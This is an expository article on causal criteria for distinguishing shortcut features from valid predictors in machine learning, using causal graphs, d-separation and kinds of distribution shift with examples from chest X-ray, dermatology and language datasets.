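# Causal criteria for telling a shortcut from a valid predictor

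## The question and the causal terms needed to answer it

A machine learning model learns to predict a label (Y, such as a diagnosis) from an input (X, such as an X-ray image) by using correlations in its training data. Some of these correlations hold wherever people use the model, while others exist only because of where or how the data was collected. When a model relies on a feature (Z) that is correlated with Y, its developers have to decide whether to remove that reliance, and they can't decide this from the strength of the correlation. Causal criteria are rules for making the decision from an account of how Z and Y came to be correlated and what may change once the model is in use.

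### A hospital mark and a patient's age

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained and tested neural networks to detect pneumonia on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1.2%) and Indiana University's hospital network (1.0%). They scored each neural network by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images, ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

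A separate network trained only to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and heat maps of its decisions highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame. The evidence that the pneumonia networks also used such cues is indirect but strong. Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how they split the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia prevalence of 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641.

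Age almost certainly predicts pneumonia in the pooled images too, since Mount Sinai's patients averaged 63.2 years and the NIH's 46.9. Few doctors would call that a shortcut, because age makes people more vulnerable to illness, including in Indiana. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) gives some support from a related outcome, survival among hospital patients. It looked for sets of predictors whose relation to survival stayed the same across patients with different numbers of other illnesses, and only age and cancer appeared in every set that passed.

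Correlation cannot distinguish the two features. Suppose that 30% of marked images and 5% of unmarked ones show pneumonia, and that the same figures hold for patients over and under 65. Any statistic computed from the feature and the label alone is then equal for both. But at a hospital that does not mark its images, the mark does not help the model predict pneumonia, while age still does. Some of age's correlation with the label in the pooled data also comes through the hospital, because Mount Sinai's older patients were also mostly inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and its labels counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. That part of the correlation would fail in Indiana, as the mark does.

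### What "shortcut" means

Researchers use "shortcut" and its near-synonym "spurious correlation" in several senses. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something an analyst thinks should not matter. A second, causal sense comes from statistics, where a correlation is spurious if it arises from coincidence or a common cause. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021), by Wang and Jordan, applies a strict version of this sense to images, defining a feature as non-spurious if adding it to an image that lacks it would change the label. By this test, a dog's face is a non-spurious feature for the label "dog", but grass is not. A third sense is based on stability. In *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (2022), Bellamy, Hernán and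 Beam define a shortcut as a feature connected to the label in training by a causal route that does not carry over to deployment.

The causal sense of "spurious" is rare in practice. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the reasons given in 287 papers for calling a correlation spurious. Failure to generalize came up in 44% of the papers, irrelevance to the task in 36%, and causality in 4%.

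Papers often combine these senses. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes shortcut features as unstable, often non-causal and not what a human would look at. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), citing Bellamy and colleagues, infers one sense from another, describing the correlation as non-causal and "therefore unreliable" once the process behind the data changes. This inference fails because a non-causal correlation can be stable. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase drives both, and neither affects the other, yet the brightness of the night will continue to predict the tide. Bellamy and colleagues don't need the inference, since one of their diagrams shows a shortcut that causes the label in the training setting but not at deployment.

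The same disagreement appears in real data. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared models across 16 tasks in areas such as health and employment, and found that models using every available feature were more accurate in new domains than models restricted to causes of the label. *Mask of Truth*, a study of chest X-ray models, counts a pacemaker as a shortcut for an enlarged heart because no causal link joins them. But heart disease can lead to both, and the pacemaker will stay informative if hospitals everywhere implant pacemakers in the same sorts of patients. Conversely, a feature that affects the label can still be called spurious. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, discuss the word "not", which earlier work had listed as spurious in tests of whether one sentence contradicts another.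 The word is needed to answer such questions, and erasing it from a model's internal representation significantly hurt performance.

From here on, a shortcut is a feature that helps prediction in training but whose link to the label fails under the changes expected at deployment. A valid predictor is a feature whose link to the label can be relied on under those changes. These definitions matter for the decision because they concern how well the model will work, which a developer can be wrong about. They also require the developer to name the expected changes, which Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely do. Naming them is necessary because no correlation survives every conceivable change. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on the deployment as well as the feature. For example, the hospital mark is a valid predictor for a model used only at Mount Sinai and the NIH, as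 long as their patients and marking habits stay the same.

The relevant change can be easy to miss. Zech and colleagues mention chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so they appear in many archived X-rays of that condition. The drain may accompany the diagnosis at every hospital, but a diagnostic tool is for patients who have not been treated yet and therefore have no drain.

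A feature can also predict reliably and still be unacceptable to use. Bell and Wang note that online comments mentioning minoritized groups are more often abusive, and that this correlation is stable. A moderation model that uses it will penalize people for harmlessly describing themselves as gay. A developer may bar the feature for that reason alone, but the argument for doing so is ethical, and showing that the correlation is stable does not rebut it.

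### Arrows, chains, forks and colliders

Deciding whether a link will last requires some account of what produced it. A causal graph records that account, with a point for each variable and arrows from causes to their direct effects. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines an arrow from A to B to mean that if A had been different, the probability or expected value of B would have been different. The test is an intervention, in which somebody sets a variable from outside. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain, so no arrow runs from the needle to the weather.

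The arrows cannot form a loop, which is why the graph is formally called a "directed acyclic graph", or DAG. An arrow shows that an effect exists but not its size or shape, so omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. *Causal Diagrams*, a technical report hosted by UCLA, adds that the graph must include every common cause of the variables in it.

Three arrangements of arrows explain how correlation passes between variables. They differ in the effect of conditioning on the middle variable, which means looking only at cases where that variable takes a particular value.

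- **Chain.** Rain wets the pavement, and wet pavement makes people slip (rain → wet pavement → slips). Rain and slips correlate. Among days when the pavement is equally wet, knowing whether it rained adds nothing, provided rain causes slips in no other way. The pavement is a mediator.
- **Fork.** Hot weather sells ice cream and burns skin (ice cream ← heat → sunburn). Ice cream sales and sunburn correlate although neither causes the other, and among equally hot days the correlation disappears. Heat is a confounder.
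- **Collider.** A flat battery stops a car from starting, and so does an empty tank (flat battery → no start ← empty tank). Across all cars the two faults may be unrelated. Once a driver knows that the car will not start, finding fuel in the tank makes a flat battery more likely.

Conditioning removes correlation in the chain and the fork, and creates it in the collider. It can happen unintentionally. If a garage takes in only cars that won't start, flat batteries and empty tanks will tend not to occur together in its records, because of how the cars were selected.

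### When a path carries correlation

In a larger graph, a path between two variables is any run of arrows joining them, whichever way the arrows point. A path is open, meaning that it carries correlation, when both of these conditions hold:

1. Nobody has conditioned on any variable along the path that is not a collider.
2. For every collider along the path, somebody has conditioned on the collider itself or on one of its descendants (its direct or indirect effects).

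The second condition mentions descendants because an effect is evidence of its cause. For example, a towing bill is nearly as good a sign that a car has died as the dead car itself. If every path between two variables is closed, they are d-separated ("d" for "directed"), and the graph implies that they are independent given the variables conditioned on. One open path normally makes them correlate, except when two paths happen to cancel exactly. DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears* demonstrates the rule interactively by letting readers click on a variable to condition on it.

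A version of the hospital case illustrates the rule. Let H be the hospital, Z the mark, Y pneumonia, and R whether an archive keeps the image. Hospitals differ in how often they mark images (H → Z) and in their patients' risk of pneumonia (H → Y). The archive is more likely to keep images that carry a mark or show pneumonia (Z → R ← Y). Two paths therefore connect the mark to pneumonia: the fork Z ← H → Y and the collider Z → R ← Y.

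| Conditioned on | Z ← H → Y | Z → R ← Y | Do Z and Y correlate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | open | closed | yes |
| H | closed | closed | no |
| R | open | open | yes |
| H and R | closed | open | yes |

The last row is the one people tend to get wrong. Suppose a single hospital has 1,000 images, half of them marked, and 10% of each half show pneumonia, so mark and disease are unrelated. If an archive keeps only the images that have a mark or show pneumonia, it holds 500 marked images, 10% of which show pneumonia, and 50 unmarked images, all of which show it. Comparing images within one hospital was the right way to deal with the fork, but the archive's selection rule has reintroduced a correlation between mark and disease.

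Bellamy and colleagues reverse the arrow between hospital and disease. In their example, illness influences which hospital admits the patient, and the hospital determines the watermark, giving the chain Y → H → Z. Conditioning on H closes that path too. Data on these three variables alone are not enough to distinguish the chain from the fork, so someone who knows how patients reach hospitals has to choose between them.

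### Shift, loss and the price of a wrong verdict

Let P be the distribution of inputs, features and labels in training, and Q the distribution at deployment. Distribution shift means that Q differs from P, and different kinds of shift call for different answers. We compare models under a shift using a fixed loss ℓ, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Ordinary training makes a model f's expected loss on the training distribution, E_P[ℓ(Y, f(X))], small, but the model's users are affected by its expected loss at deployment, E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))].

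In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs, with equal numbers of each animal. The rule "dog if there is a watermark" then has an expected loss of 0.2. If the watermark instead appears on half of each class, the expected loss is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

Removing the influence of a feature Z from a model means that the model's prediction no longer varies with Z when everything Z does not affect stays the same. Deleting the obvious trace of Z may not achieve this. Bellamy and colleagues suggest cropping watermarks out of X-rays, which works if the watermark is the only sign of the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. A network could therefore still adjust its predictions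 to the hospital after such a mark is removed.

Dropping a useful feature and keeping an unreliable one both lower performance, and Clark and colleagues' results include an example of each. When the watermark kept its link to the label, a network trained on data with that link scored an AUC of 0.923, against 0.887 for one trained on data where the watermark was uninformative, so giving up the feature would have lowered AUC by 0.036. When the link was gone, the first network fell to 0.790 and the second scored 0.886, so keeping the feature lowered AUC by 0.096. Which error is worse depends on the size of these losses and on how likely the link is to break.

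How much predictive performance a model loses when a shortcut is removed also depends on the method of removal. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) predicted which of two optimization algorithms would do better on a given problem. They then rescaled the problems' values in a way that changed many input features but not the algorithms' behaviour. A model using all the features explained 85% of the variance in the outcome on the original problems and 23% on the rescaled ones. Restricting the model to features that the rescaling could not change gave 45% on both. Recomputing the features from the rank order of the values, which is all that these algorithms use, gave 66% on both.

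## Drawing the graph: how the feature and the label came to be correlated

A graph for this decision needs the input X, the label Y, the feature Z and whatever connects them. Five questions, taken in order, will usually produce one:

1. Does the label cause the input, or does the input cause the label?
2. Does Z cause Y, or does Y cause Z?
3. Do Z and Y share a cause?
4. Did the way people collected the data link Z and Y?
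5. Is part of the input tied to both Z and Y?

A feature and a label can be connected in several ways at once, and each connection adds a path that may carry correlation. Most of the information about which connections exist comes from people who know how the data was produced, such as whoever wrote the labelling instructions or decided which patients to scan.

### Whether the label or the input came first

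A prediction task is causal if it predicts an effect from its causes, and anti-causal if it predicts a cause from its effects. A correction that suits one can fail in the other. For images, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. If so, the image causes the label.

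They apply the test to photographs of skin lesions. An edit might change whether a dermatologist who looks at a lesion calls it "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", so predicting that opinion is a causal task. An edit would not change the result of a biopsy, in which a laboratory examines a tissue sample. The biopsy result stands in for the cancer itself, which gave the lesion its appearance, so predicting it is anti-causal. The photographs could be identical in the two tasks.

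*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) gives a rule of thumb for text. If someone produced the label from the input, or the input from the label, whichever existed first is usually the cause. Otherwise, the two might only share a cause. The order in which things are recorded can also mislead. A biopsy result arrives after the photograph, for example, but the cancer was there before both.

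The rule applies clearly to some common datasets. Shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful, so predicting the votes from the text is causal. Veitch and colleagues treat predicting a film's star rating from a review as anti-causal, because the reviewer's opinion of the film shapes the text.

MNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, is also anti-causal. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced it, describes giving crowdworkers a sentence and asking them to write three more: one that must be true if the first is, one that must be false, and one that could be either. Each label therefore existed before the sentence written to fit it, and "not" is so common in the contradictions because the assigned label led workers to use it. *OCNLI* (2020), which built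 a similar dataset in Chinese, notes that people tend to create a contradiction in the simplest way, such as by negating the original sentence.

The same task can have the opposite causal direction. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators labelled finished sentence pairs, so the text caused the label. Jin and colleagues describe a similar reversal in question answering. For SQuAD, annotators wrote questions to fit a preselected passage, whereas Natural Questions began with real search queries and added answers afterwards. Predicting the answer is therefore anti-causal in SQuAD and causal in Natural Questions, but developers often pool such datasets without accounting for this difference.

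Whether a review causes its star rating or the rating causes the review is less clear than the film example suggests. Some reviewers choose a rating and then justify it, while others weigh up the good and bad points in writing and then choose. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to tell these cases apart using only the reviews. They scored the sentiment of every sentence in reviews of at least five sentences. They classed the review as the cause if the star rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, and the rating as the cause if it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one. By this measure, the review came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews.

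Those shares are weak evidence, because the method assumes that quick judgements give extra weight to the peak and end of an experience, and nobody asked the reviewers how they reached their ratings. But a developer who can't ask them either has little reason to assume that the causal direction is the same for every review in a dataset. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu and Jin, 2023) adds a third possibility, in which an outside annotator reads the review and infers the writer's rating. The text then causes the label, however the writer reached the rating.

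Labels taken from radiologists' reports can be ambiguous too. A radiologist may base a report on the image alone or also on blood tests, in which case the disease also affects the label through the test results. Castro and colleagues recommend stating which assumption was chosen, since there may be no single correct answer.

### The roles a feature can play

The next three questions are about how Z relates to the label. The table lists six possible roles. The examples about smoking, weight loss, dementia and asthma come from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026), the one about age comes from *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023), and the one about reviews comes from Veitch and colleagues.

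| Role of Z | Example of Z | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the label | Smoking, when predicting lung cancer | smoking → lung cancer |
| Confounder of the label and the input | Age, when predicting Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan | scan ← age → Alzheimer's |
| Mediator | A review's length, when predicting helpful votes | enthusiasm → length → votes |
| Effect of the label | Weight loss, when predicting lung cancer | lung cancer → weight loss |
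| Effect of the label's causes | A prescription for the dementia drug donepezil, when predicting severe dementia two years later | prescription ← brain degeneration → severe dementia |
| Linked by selection only | Asthma, when predicting heart failure among hospital patients | asthma → admission ← heart failure |

The roles overlap. A mediator is also a cause of the label, but it has its own row because an earlier cause acts through it. Smoking becomes a confounder of the label and the input if the input is a chest X-ray that shows other damage from smoking.

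A feature's causal role isn't enough to tell whether it is a shortcut. In the dementia example, a protein marker of Alzheimer's disease has the same role as the prescription, but Butler and colleagues expect only the marker to stay reliable, because clinics differ in how early they prescribe the drug.

A feature can also be connected to the label in more than one way. Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion before photographing it. Butler and colleagues point out that doctors mark the areas that look suspicious, which gives the path disease → appearance → marks. Clinics also differ in their marking habits and in which patients they refer for biopsy, which creates a second path between the marks and the biopsy result. A graph with only the second path would represent the marks as purely an artefact of the clinic and omit the information they carry about the doctor's opinion.

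### Confounding and selection

A common cause and a selection rule can produce the same correlation. Confounding creates it in the population before anyone collects data, whereas selection can create it in the sample alone.

Veitch and colleagues illustrate confounding with product reviews. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book buyers may also be more likely to mark reviews as helpful. Product type then creates a correlation between positive sentiment and helpful votes, even if positive sentiment doesn't make a review more helpful. They illustrate selection with a hypothetical dataset of films that each have at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, the horror films in the dataset will have unusually high ratings.

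Selection can even make a disease look protective. In the asthma example, asthma and heart failure are independent in the general population, but each can put someone in hospital. Hospital patients without asthma therefore tend to have more severe heart failure than those with it. A model trained on the hospital's records would learn to predict a lower risk of readmission with heart failure for patients with asthma.

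One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the correlation would remain if the dataset included everyone. The records alone can't show this because they leave out patients whom the hospital did not admit. Butler and colleagues suggest obtaining data on those patients or relying on outside knowledge that the two conditions are unrelated.

### A concept and its trace in the input

Z is usually a concept, such as a patient's age, but a model that reads scans has access only to age's trace in the scan, such as thinner bones. The concept and the trace need separate nodes in the graph because age can cause disease, while retouching a scan to make the patient look younger does not change the patient's risk. Veitch and colleagues similarly treat a negation word in MNLI as a sign of the writer's unobserved intention to use negation.

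Traces vary greatly in strength. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to identify patients' sex from medical images. The AUC was 0.98 or higher on two sets of chest X-rays, 0.723 on photographs of skin and 0.642 on images of the back of the eye.

They then tested whether the strength of the trace affects how much bias a model learns from biased labels. For 11 combinations of dataset and patient group, they relabelled 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy and trained models to detect disease. Accuracy on correctly labelled data did not fall significantly when the AUC for identifying the group was below 0.9. Performance on the mislabelled group fell further as the groups became easier to identify. A concept strongly linked to the label may therefore have little influence on a model that can barely detect it.

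The fifth question asks about the content of the input. Veitch and colleagues divide the input into three parts according to its causal ties. Suppose that Y is the number of helpful votes a review receives and Z is its sentiment:

- **The part that Z does not influence.** The topic may affect how helpful the review is, but the reviewer's sentiment doesn't determine it.
- **The part with no causal tie to Y.** Changing "great shoes" to "bad shoes" changes the sentiment, and it may make no difference to how useful readers find the review.
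- **The part tied to both.** Enthusiasm may lead a reviewer to write in more detail, and readers may find the detail helpful.

With this division, an analyst doesn't have to list every property of a text and draw arrows for each, or identify the words or pixels that make up each part. Sometimes the parts can be identified, though. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that classifies skin lesions, with race as Z, and suggests that the lesion's pixels might be the part that the disease causes, and skin pigmentation the part that carries information about race.

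The part tied to both Z and Y is a mediator in a causal task, as in sentiment → detail → votes, and a collider in an anti-causal task, where Z and Y both affect it. For example, brain shrinkage is a collider because both ageing and Alzheimer's disease cause it. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* warns that a classifier that uses only shrinkage may misdiagnose younger people with the disease and healthy older people. A model that takes the scan as input in effect conditions on shrinkage, which makes age informative because the same amount of shrinkage is stronger evidence of disease at 55 than at 85.

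### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

In medical imaging, Jones and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms that can make a patient's group useful for predicting a diagnosis. They separate the patient's actual condition, here called D, from the recorded label Y, which may be wrong. Z is the group, such as sex or race. The later paper by Jones and colleagues defines each mechanism by a probability that differs between groups:

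- **Prevalence disparity.** P(D|Z) differs, meaning that the condition is more common in one group. Alzheimer's disease, for instance, is more common in older people.
- **Presentation disparity.** The probability of the image's disease-related features, given D and Z, differs, so the same condition looks different in each group. Breast cancer appears differently in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density.
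- **Annotation disparity.** P(Y|D,Z) differs, meaning that patients with the same condition receive different labels. This could happen if software extracts the labels from radiologists' reports and reads English better than Spanish.

Either a direct causal link or selection can produce any of the three, so the same figures can have very different explanations. Suppose an archive's labels show a lung disease in 20% of men's chest X-rays and 10% of women's.

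Suppose men in a dataset are labeled as having a disease twice as often as women. Prevalence could explain this if men have the disease twice as often, or if women with the disease tend to go to a different hospital. Annotation could explain it if 20% of both sexes have the disease but doctors record only half of the women's cases. Presentation could explain it if 20% of both sexes have the disease and the labels come from reading scans, but women are scanned earlier, when half of their cases are not yet visible.

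If the labels came from an accurate laboratory test instead, a presentation disparity would leave the recorded rate at 20% for both sexes. Sex could still help a model, because a faint shadow would be stronger evidence of disease in a woman than in a man. Equal recorded rates therefore do not rule out this mechanism.

The same explanations apply to race. In one of Jones and colleagues' examples, unequal access to dermatology clinics changes how common skin cancer appears to be among patients of different races. If people in one group reach a clinic only when a lesion looks serious, for example, the share of their lesions that are malignant will be higher in the clinic's records than in the group as a whole.

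The explanation affects what a good model should do. If women really have the disease half as often, a model that takes sex into account may be more accurate. If doctors miss half of women's cases, the same model will learn to miss them too. Testing it on more images from the archive won't reveal the problem, because their labels contain the same mistakes.

### What data can and cannot reveal

Jones and colleagues give a pair of medical examples for each mechanism and note that observational data can't distinguish the two graphs in a pair. Markov equivalence partly explains why. Two graphs are Markov-equivalent if they imply the same conditional and unconditional independences between variables. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) explain in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that even a perfect algorithm can't choose between such graphs without further assumptions or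 an experiment.

Data can still rule out some graphs, because a collider leaves a pattern of independences that chains and forks do not. If smoking and an unrelated gene both cause lung cancer, reversing either arrow would remove that pattern, so we can infer the directions from the data. With data on only smoking and cancer, an arrow in either direction fits. If X, Y and Z are correlated with one another, and conditioning on any one of them leaves the other two dependent, six graphs fit, one for each order of the variables.

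Those six assume that no unobserved variable affects more than one of the three. Jahn and colleagues proved that if hidden common causes are allowed, the average number of equivalent graphs grows at least exponentially with the square of the number of variables. Many of these graphs differ even in which variables have an arrow between them. Without hidden common causes, this average is small if every graph is equally likely, but most such graphs are dense with arrows. Among sparse graphs, which Jahn and colleagues consider more realistic, the average grows exponentially with the number of variables.

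Time order rules out some possibilities. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) sorts variables into tiers, such as the successive waves of a long-running health study, and forbids arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. For example, a disease at 60 can't cause a person's sex at birth. But time order can't rule out a shared cause, because that cause may have come before both variables.

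Knowledge of the mechanism can narrow the set of possible graphs further. *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a method that lets experts specify direct causal relations for this purpose. Its theoretical results assume that the experts are right, so a mistake could exclude the correct graph.

Data from several sites can help determine the direction of an arrow, because a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect often vary separately. Hospitals may differ in how many of their patients smoke, for instance, while smoking raises the risk of cancer by the same amount everywhere. If an analyst models smoking as an effect of cancer, both the cancer rate and the apparent effect of cancer on smoking will usually differ between hospitals. *Causal de Finetti* (2022) uses this kind of asymmetry to find the direction.

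Its simulations used between 100 and 4,000 sites for two variables, and 10,000 for three. Few developers have data from so many hospitals. *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (2025) shows that an analyst with only two sites may be able to locate a single change between them. But if the sites differ both in the unexplained variation in a treatment and in a hidden confounder, the data can't determine the treatment's effect.

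### When experts disagree about the graph

Some disagreements are only about detail. In an example from *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020), two experts advise an aid agency on famine. Both believe that rainfall affects crop yields, but one thinks political conflict can also cause famine directly, while the other thinks it acts only through an intermediate step. The paper gives conditions under which one expert's model counts as a more detailed account of the same causes, so that the agency can merge the two. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) extends the method to experts who draw different graphs because they specialize in different parts of the problem. For example, a radiologist might include the scanner's settings and leave out smoking, while an epidemiologist does the reverse.

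If the experts contradict each other, the developer can keep every plausible graph and see what each implies. *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence* (2025) applies this approach to estimating causal effects and looks for answers that hold across a set of candidate graphs. Sometimes the dispute doesn't matter. In the watermark example, comparing patients within one hospital works whichever way the arrow between hospital and illness runs.

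When the graphs lead to different decisions, the developer can look for evidence about the disputed arrow. If one expert thinks that women have a disease less often and another thinks that doctors overlook it in women, they could retest a random sample of men and women recorded as healthy. A higher rate of missed cases among the women would support the second expert. If no such test is possible, the developer has to choose a graph, disclose that choice, and explain what would follow if the graph were wrong. Butler and colleagues accept that graphs of real systems are often incomplete or mistaken, but argue that even a basic one can help in choosing a strategy.

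## Stating what may change at deployment and testing whether a feature stays reliable

The graph so far describes only how the training data arose. To judge whether a correlation will last, the developer also has to add what may change at deployment.

### Marking the changes on the graph

Researchers show what may change at deployment with a shift node, S, which stands for the setting the data comes from. It might equal 1 for the hospital that supplied the training data and 2 for a hospital that wants to use the model. An arrow from S to a variable means that the process that produces the variable from its causes may differ in the new setting. Leaving that arrow out is a claim that the process will stay the same.

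Butler and colleagues give an example in which a health service screens people for lung cancer only if they are aged 55 to 74 and have smoked. If the service began to screen other people too, doctors would find some cancers before the patients had lost much weight. This would change the relationship between weight loss and lung cancer. The graph therefore needs an arrow from the screening policy to weight loss, but not to lung cancer, because screening doesn't affect who develops the disease.

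### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of the input X, the label Y and the feature Z is a product of simpler distributions, and each kind of shift changes one of them. As before, P refers to training and Q to deployment.

- **Association shift:** Q(X,Y,Z) = P(Y) Q(Z|Y) P(X|Y,Z). A hospital's technicians start putting a metal token on every X-ray, whereas the training hospitals used tokens mostly where pneumonia was common. Pneumonia is as common as before and looks the same, but the token no longer says anything about it.
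- **Population shift:** Q(X,Y,Z) = Q(Z) P(Y|Z) P(X|Y,Z). A clinic in a retirement town adopts a model for detecting heart disease. Its patients are older than those in the training data, but the risk at any given age is the same.
- **Measurement shift:** Q(X,Y,Z) = P(Y,Z) Q(X|Y,Z). A hospital uses different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings. The feature itself can also be affected, for example if a clinic replaces measured body mass index with patients' own reports.
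- **No shift:** Q(X,Y,Z) = P(X,Y,Z). The training hospital uses the model on next month's patients, with the same equipment and habits. Every correlation remains useful, and removing a feature can't improve on the best possible predictor.

The first two are easy to confuse. Suppose that heart disease affects 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones. If half of the training patients are older, then 80% of those with heart disease are older. In a town where 80% of patients are older, the share of heart disease patients who are older rises to 94%. P(Z|Y) has changed, as it would in an association shift, but P(Y|Z) has not. The share of all patients with heart disease has also risen, from 12.5% to 17%, whereas an association shift leaves P(Y) fixed. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, point out that,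 for this reason, a fixed P(Y) is often unrealistic in medicine.

Misidentifying the kind of shift can lead to the wrong correction. In a hypothetical case from Butler and colleagues, a model that predicts sepsis fails at a second hospital, and investigators reweight the data to correct for the difference in inputs. Reweighting barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitors and the readings need recalibrating.

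Other papers classify shifts differently. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes correlation shift, in which a spurious correlation changes or reverses, from diversity shift, in which the new inputs come from a region the training data did not cover. The common term "covariate shift" means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) does not. Butler and colleagues object that such terms don't specify whether the inputs cause the label or result from it. They also note that several shifts usually happen together in healthcare, in which case S has several arrows.

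### Testing a set of features

A set of features is stable if, given those features, the label Y is d-separated from the shift node S. The probability of the label given the features is then the same in training and deployment. To test this, a developer lists every path between S and Y and checks whether conditioning on the features blocks all of them.

Suppose that low vitamin D (Z) predicts pneumonia (Y) in a hospital's records, and that pneumonia causes a shadow on the chest X-ray (W, the core feature). Low vitamin D might make people more vulnerable to pneumonia. Alternatively, frailty (C), which the hospital did not record, might cause both, because frail people spend less time outdoors and catch infections more easily. The model will be used in a region that gives out vitamin D supplements, so there is an arrow from S to Z. The two possible graphs are:

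- **Z causes Y:** S → Z → Y → W
- **Z and Y share a hidden cause:** S → Z ← C → Y → W

In the first graph, the only path from S to Y passes through Z, the middle of a chain. Conditioning on Z closes this path, which is otherwise open. In the second graph, Z is a collider, so the path is closed until someone conditions on Z. Conditioning on W makes no difference in either graph, because W is not on the path and is not an effect of Z except through Y.

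| Features used | Z causes Y | Z and Y share a hidden cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | unstable | stable |
| W | unstable | stable |
| Z | stable | unstable |
| W and Z | stable | unstable |

If low vitamin D causes pneumonia, every conclusion is reversed, although the feature, the correlation and the supplement programme are the same. The supplements reduce the number of cases, but people who still have low vitamin D face the same risk as before. A model that leaves out vitamin D would use the wrong rate of pneumonia. For example, suppose the shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. A patient with a shadow has a 67% chance of pneumonia if 20% of all patients have the disease, but only a 47% chance if 10% do.

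If frailty causes both low vitamin D and pneumonia, the supplements don't prevent pneumonia. They raise the vitamin D levels of some frail people, so the level becomes a worse guide to frailty and therefore to pneumonia. The model should then use the shadow alone.

That may be hard to arrange if the feature also leaves a trace in the input. For example, low vitamin D can thin the bones, and a model that reads the whole X-ray could pick up the thinning without being given a vitamin D level. Blaas and colleagues study this case, where both Z and Y affect the input. They recommend using the input and Z together when Z causes Y. When Z and Y share a hidden cause, neither the whole input alone nor the input with Z is stable in general.

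Blaas and colleagues also simulated the graph in which Z causes Y, with Z present in 40% of the training cases. They chose an extreme setting, in which the relation between the input and the disease reversed depending on whether Z was present. A predictor that used only the input did worse than guessing when Z was present in more than 80% of the deployment cases, while one that also used Z stayed close to the best possible performance. In a milder setting, leaving Z out made little difference.

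No set of features is stable if S points directly at Y, because no variable lies between them to condition on. This happens when the definition of the label changes. Butler and colleagues mention sepsis, whose official criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure. An arrow from S to the input also causes instability if the label affects the input. The input is then a collider (S → X ← Y), and using it for prediction opens the path between S and Y. This is why the sepsis model needed its readings recalibrated.

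If a set of features passes the test, the correct prediction from them stays the same at deployment, but the model might not have learned it. For example, the relation between age and disease may be stable, but a model trained on nobody over 80 has seen no examples of patients aged 90. If the features fail, the relation may change, but the test doesn't show by how much.

### When no useful set is stable

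Sometimes the empty set is the only feature set that passes. A model with no features can only output how common the label is, which doesn't help a doctor diagnose anyone. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) gives an example in which a model predicts lung cancer (Y) from chest pain and aspirin use (Z). Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data does not record, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin because of the risk of heart disease. Hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin, so S points to aspirin use.

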